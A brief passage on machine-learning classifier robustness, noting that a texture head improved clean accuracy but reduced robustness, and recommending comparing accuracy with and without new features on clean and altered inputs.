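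Added features can make a classifier less robust even when they improve its accuracy on clean inputs, as Xiao and colleagues' texture head did. The final check should therefore compare accuracy on the task with and without the new features, on both clean and altered inputs.
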